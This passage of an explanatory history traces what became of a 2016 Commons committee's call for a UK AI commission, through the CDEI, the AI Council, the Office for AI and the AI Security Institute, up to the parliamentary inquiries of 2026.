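The government took longer to create a leadership body. It set up the Robotics Growth Partnership in 2019, more than four years after Clark's promise. The partnership brought together government, academia and industry, much as the MPs had wanted. One of its two chairs was David Lane, who had written RAS 2020 with Buckingham.

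However, the government would not write a single strategy. In September 2019 another select committee, the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, asked for a national robot and AI strategy by the end of 2020. The government replied in *Automation and the future of work* (2020) that workplaces automate with very different technologies, so one overarching strategy might not be the most effective approach. It preferred separate schemes for areas such as manufacturing and driverless cars. This argument is reasonable, and the MPs of 2016 had not considered it. In the same reply, ministers conceded that the UK had "failed to take the lead" in the previous wave of industrial robots and said they had committed £447 million to robotics projects since 2014.

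The next strategy also came from outside government. The Robotics Growth Partnership's *Smart Machines Strategy 2035* (2025) set out a ten-year plan, which the science minister, Patrick Vallance, welcomed by letter. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has since replaced the Partnership with a Robotics Advisory Group, which it describes as informal. The group advises ministers and senior officials. It meets four times a year, according to the National Robotarium, a robotics centre whose chief executive is a member of the group. The MPs had wanted a council with a larger role, which would include helping to write a national strategy.

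By 2026 the government had turned to the problem Wilson described, getting existing robots into ordinary businesses. In March a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament about "£52m Robotics Adoption Hubs" that would give firms expert help, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The £52 million is the budget for a wider programme that runs from April 2026 to March 2030 and also covers national coordination and skills projects, according to UKRI's *Robotics adoption programme*. Innovate UK offered up to £38 million in its competition to run the hubs, *Robotics Adoption Hubs*, and in summer 2026 it offered up to £2 million more for a body to coordinate them.

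## Was the commission ever created?

No government created the commission. In November 2017 ministers announced three other bodies, which took on some of the work the MPs had planned for the commission. By early 2024 none of the three still existed in its original form.

### The Turing Institute's offer

The Alan Turing Institute was willing to host the commission. On 21 October 2016, nine days after the report came out, the institute's chief executive, Alan Wilson, wrote to Metcalfe, the committee's new chair. If the recommendation went ahead, Wilson wrote, the institute "would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Metcalfe said he was pleased that the institute was "ready to lead" the new body.

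Tech Monitor, which quoted both men, described this as a big step towards an AI ethics board. That was premature, because the government had not yet responded to the MPs and a commission meant to advise ministers would need their support.

### Why ministers pointed to the academies

According to the committee's May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*, the government replied in January 2017 that the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, were already working on the matter.

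The academies had started their review independently of the MPs. On the day the MPs' report appeared, the Royal Society (2016) said that the two academies were conducting a "rapid review" of data science and of technologies such as machine learning, and would recommend how to govern them. Ministers therefore responded to the request for a permanent body by citing a temporary project that was already under way.

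The project's co-chairs, the plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the lawyer Genevra Richardson, responded to the reply in a Royal Society statement (2017). They welcomed "the government's signal that it will draw on expertise" to establish principles and regulation for AI, but did not mention the commission.

The British Academy and Royal Society reported in June 2017. They proposed principles for the use of data, with "human flourishing" as the overriding aim, and a new body to act as steward of the whole system. It would monitor how laws, regulators and professional standards fitted together and where they left gaps. Ministers had cited the academies when the MPs asked for a standing body, and the academies were now recommending one too. They then held a seminar on what the body might do, which their *Data management* summarises.

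The Commons committee complained in 2018 that the academies had covered important principles of data protection but had not dealt with algorithms more generally. This was a reasonable criticism of the government's reply, since ministers had offered a review of data governance in response to a report on AI.

### The council that became a research group

The Council of Data Ethics was not created either. The MPs had treated its creation as settled, but ministers had promised less. Their reply of April 2016, printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), accepted the case for independent oversight and said the government "will consider how a Council for Data Science Ethics should be established". They called the Turing Institute "well placed to play a leading role" but did not decide to put the council there.

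Ministers also gave it a more commercial purpose than the MPs had. They expected clearer guidance to let data science develop "more quickly and appropriately" and give the UK an advantage over other countries.

On 17 January 2017, the day after the government replied to the AI report, the institute named the members of a Data Ethics Group. Its chair was Luciano Floridi, the Oxford philosopher who had co-written the paper disputing a "right to explanation" in EU law. According to *Luciano Floridi to Chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group* (Floridi, 2017), the six academics would direct the institute's research on data ethics, advise colleagues on good practice and support public dialogue.

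The group had the same subject and location as the promised council, but the announcement did not mention the council or give the group any role in advising the government. The MPs evidently did not regard it as the oversight body their predecessors had called for. In May 2018 they noted that more than two years had passed since that call, and they looked to the planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to take on the role.

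### Three new bodies

The government also commissioned a review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, published it in October 2017. In its *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017), the Royal Society said it had contributed to the review and was pleased to see its own recommendations on digital skills reflected there. Hall and Pesenti proposed creating an AI Council and making the Turing Institute the national institute for AI as well as data science.

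The following month, the government announced three bodies in its Industrial Strategy:

- The AI Council, led by industry, would champion research and innovation and encourage a more diverse AI workforce.
- The Office for AI, a team of civil servants, would support the council. It also acted as the council's secretariat, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.
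- The CDEI, with £9 million, would review how existing rules governed data and AI, and advise ministers on "ethical, safe and innovative uses" of both.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and the AI Council took some time to set up. In April 2018 the government announced an interim CDEI and promised to put the permanent one "on a statutory footing in due course". It published its plans for the permanent centre that November in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The same month, a minister told the Lords that the AI Council had a chair but did not yet exist, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

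In the same debate a peer complained about "the confusion of bodies that seem to be being set up", and could not work out from the government's papers how they all fitted together (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018)). The MPs had worried in 2016 that nobody was in charge of AI, but two years later several bodies shared responsibility for it. For example, the UK government had told the Lords in June 2018 that all three would work jointly on data trusts, a scheme for organisations to share data on agreed terms.

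| | Proposed commission | CDEI | AI Council | Office for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing status | Permanent | Permanent in intention, but never put into law | Expert committee, 2019–2023 | Unit of civil servants |
| Independence | Outside government, at the Turing Institute | Outside board, staff in a ministry | Outside advisers | None |
| Setting principles | Main task | Advice on good practice | Not a main task | Helped to write the government's |
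| Advising on regulation | Yes, including limits on AI's development | Yes | Mostly advice on strategy | Made policy for ministers |
| Breadth of membership | Many disciplines, industry, campaigners and the public | Business, philosophy, regulation, Parliament and the Church | Industry, universities and public sector | Officials |
| Public dialogue | Required | Surveys and workshops | Not a main task | Official consultations |

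The CDEI was the closest match to the proposed commission. Its chair was Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data company, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response*. The board members listed by the UK government included a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, an executive from the software company Sage, the Bishop of Oxford and Floridi. The board had nearly the mixture the MPs had wanted.

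But its staff worked inside the ministry it advised, and none of the three bodies was given the commission's task of advising on limits to AI's development.

Some public dialogue moved outside government. In 2017 the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, announced a "Convention on Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence", which became the Ada Lovelace Institute the next year. Like the proposed commission, the institute was independent and interested in public opinion, but it had no official duty to advise ministers, who did not have to reply to it.

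### Did the MPs' report lead to any of this?

The people involved credited others, not the committee, for the AI ethics centre that the government announced in November 2017. The timing could suggest a link, because the committee had asked for an AI commission 13 months earlier, in October 2016.

In December 2017 a business minister, Claire Perry, told Parliament that the AI Council followed from Hall and Pesenti's review, and described the ethics centre (the CDEI) as part of the same framework (Parallel Parliament). The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) says the academies' proposal for better stewardship had "in part" led to the centre. When Theresa May described the centre at Davos in January 2018, the academies said in the British Academy's *Response to Prime Minister's speech on national centre for ethical oversight* (2018) that her plans reflected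 their own calls for a stewardship body.

The academies were praising their own work, and Nuffield had campaigned for their recommendation, so neither is neutral. The Commons committee had just as much reason to claim credit, but *Algorithms in decision-making* does not say that the 2016 report led to the CDEI. It recounts the history from the Council of Data Ethics to the proposed commission and then the CDEI, which it calls "a welcome initiative".

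The MPs may have strengthened the academies' case by showing that Parliament also wanted a permanent body. However, the academies had started work before the MPs reported, and there is no record of ministers or the academies citing the MPs' recommendation as a reason for the CDEI.

The report's influence is easier to document within Parliament. The 2018 committee reused its definition of AI, weaknesses included, and said that concerns about biased and unaccountable algorithms echoed those of its predecessors. It then asked for much more specific action than the MPs had in 2016. As UK Parliament records, it wanted the CDEI to:

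- examine how training data and the make-up of development teams produce bias;
- assess audits, codes of practice and the certification of developers;
- consider how people could challenge decisions that significantly affected them;
- review how well each sector's regulator oversaw algorithms.

The committee also wanted the centre to report to Parliament every year and the government to publish a list of the important algorithms it used. But the idea for this inquiry came from Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science, not from the AI report. She had suggested it when the committee asked the public what to investigate.

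The CDEI took up some of these subjects. It published a review of algorithmic bias in November 2020, and a year later it helped to produce a standard form for public bodies to record the algorithms they used. This was roughly the list the 2018 committee had asked for, but it was very different from anything the MPs had specified in 2016.

A separate House of Lords committee on AI, which published *AI in the UK* in April 2018, is more visibly connected to the CDEI because two of its members, Baroness Rock and the Bishop of Oxford, joined the centre's board. The committee proposed five principles for a voluntary AI code, the kind of work the MPs had meant their commission to do. It also thought existing regulation was sufficient for the time being.

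Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, treat the MPs' report as an early example of the view, which lasted for years, that the UK should study AI before regulating it. They connect the CDEI with growing concern about social media and algorithms, not with the proposed commission. They also note that the Lords committee had suggested holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019, and that the UK eventually held one at Bletchley Park in 2023. Here too, the order of events is little evidence of influence, since a different prime minister called the summit, a year after ChatGPT had changed the politics of AI.

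### The government writes its own principles

The commission's main task was to establish principles for AI, but government departments did this instead. David Leslie of the Turing Institute wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for public bodies, which the government published in 2019, but rules for those outside the public sector took longer.

In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government said it would consider whether to keep relying on existing regulators, remove some rules or write new ones that applied to every sector. It admitted that separate regulators might contradict each other or overlap. Four regulators formed a forum in 2020 to coordinate their work on digital matters.

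The next summer, ministers chose to rely on existing regulators and gave them common principles. Ritchie and colleagues quote the policy paper's main argument, that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Jennings had told the MPs the same in 2016. Ministers also told regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures, and to focus on high-risk concerns instead of "hypothetical" ones. A white paper in March 2023 settled on five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision.

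The government consulted the kinds of people the MPs had wanted on the commission, but its officials held the pen.

### How the new bodies ended

The AI Council ended in 2023. That September the government disbanded the CDEI's board of outside advisers, and in February 2024 it renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Office for AI became part of the same department's policy staff.

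Ministers could do all this without a vote because they had never kept their promise to put the CDEI into law. In 2011 they had just as easily abolished the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, Mulgan's model for an AI commission. The MPs had not asked for their commission to be set up by statute, so it would have faced the same risk, although being based outside government might have given it some protection.

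By then attention had shifted to the most powerful AI models. In November 2023 the government created the AI Safety Institute within the same department. The institute tests such models for dangerous abilities. It has technical staff and access to models from leading companies, neither of which the MPs had proposed for the commission, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

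In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The UK now had something like the standing body Huw Price had wanted in 2016 to protect long-term concerns, but the institute had set aside bias, one of the MPs' main worries.

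The Turing Institute, which had once offered to lead the country's thinking on AI ethics, also came under pressure to change direction. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute, telling it to put defence and national security at the centre of its work and suggesting that its longer-term funding might depend on reform. In August some of its staff complained to the charity regulator about how it was run, and in September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure.

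### From "too soon" to a promised law

The Commons committee returned to the subject in October 2022 with an inquiry into the governance of AI. Several of the same people were still involved. Metcalfe, Stringer and Greg Clark, the former minister who had promised the robotics council, were among the members present at a hearing in February 2023, and Wendy Hall was a witness (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee).

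*The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the inquiry's interim report from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, set out twelve challenges. Bias, privacy, unexplained decisions, liability and jobs were familiar from 2016. Others, such as copyright and access to computing power, were new, and the list now included a possible threat to human existence. The MPs asked for a narrowly drawn AI bill in the next parliamentary session because they feared that the UK would otherwise fall behind the EU and the United States. Their predecessors had thought it too soon for sector-wide rules.

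The government did not introduce one. The final report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published during an election campaign, was more cautious. It said the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators' powers proved inadequate.

The new Labour government went further in its January 2025 reply. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Existing regulators would continue to cover how people used AI. That month, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the foreword to the government's response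 to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

Ritchie and colleagues wrote that the government had still not passed the promised law by July 2025. They proposed a flexible regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator would go beyond the MPs' commission, which could only have advised ministers to set limits.

Parliament has also returned to the subject of jobs. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned three ministers in its final evidence session on AI, business and the future of the workforce.
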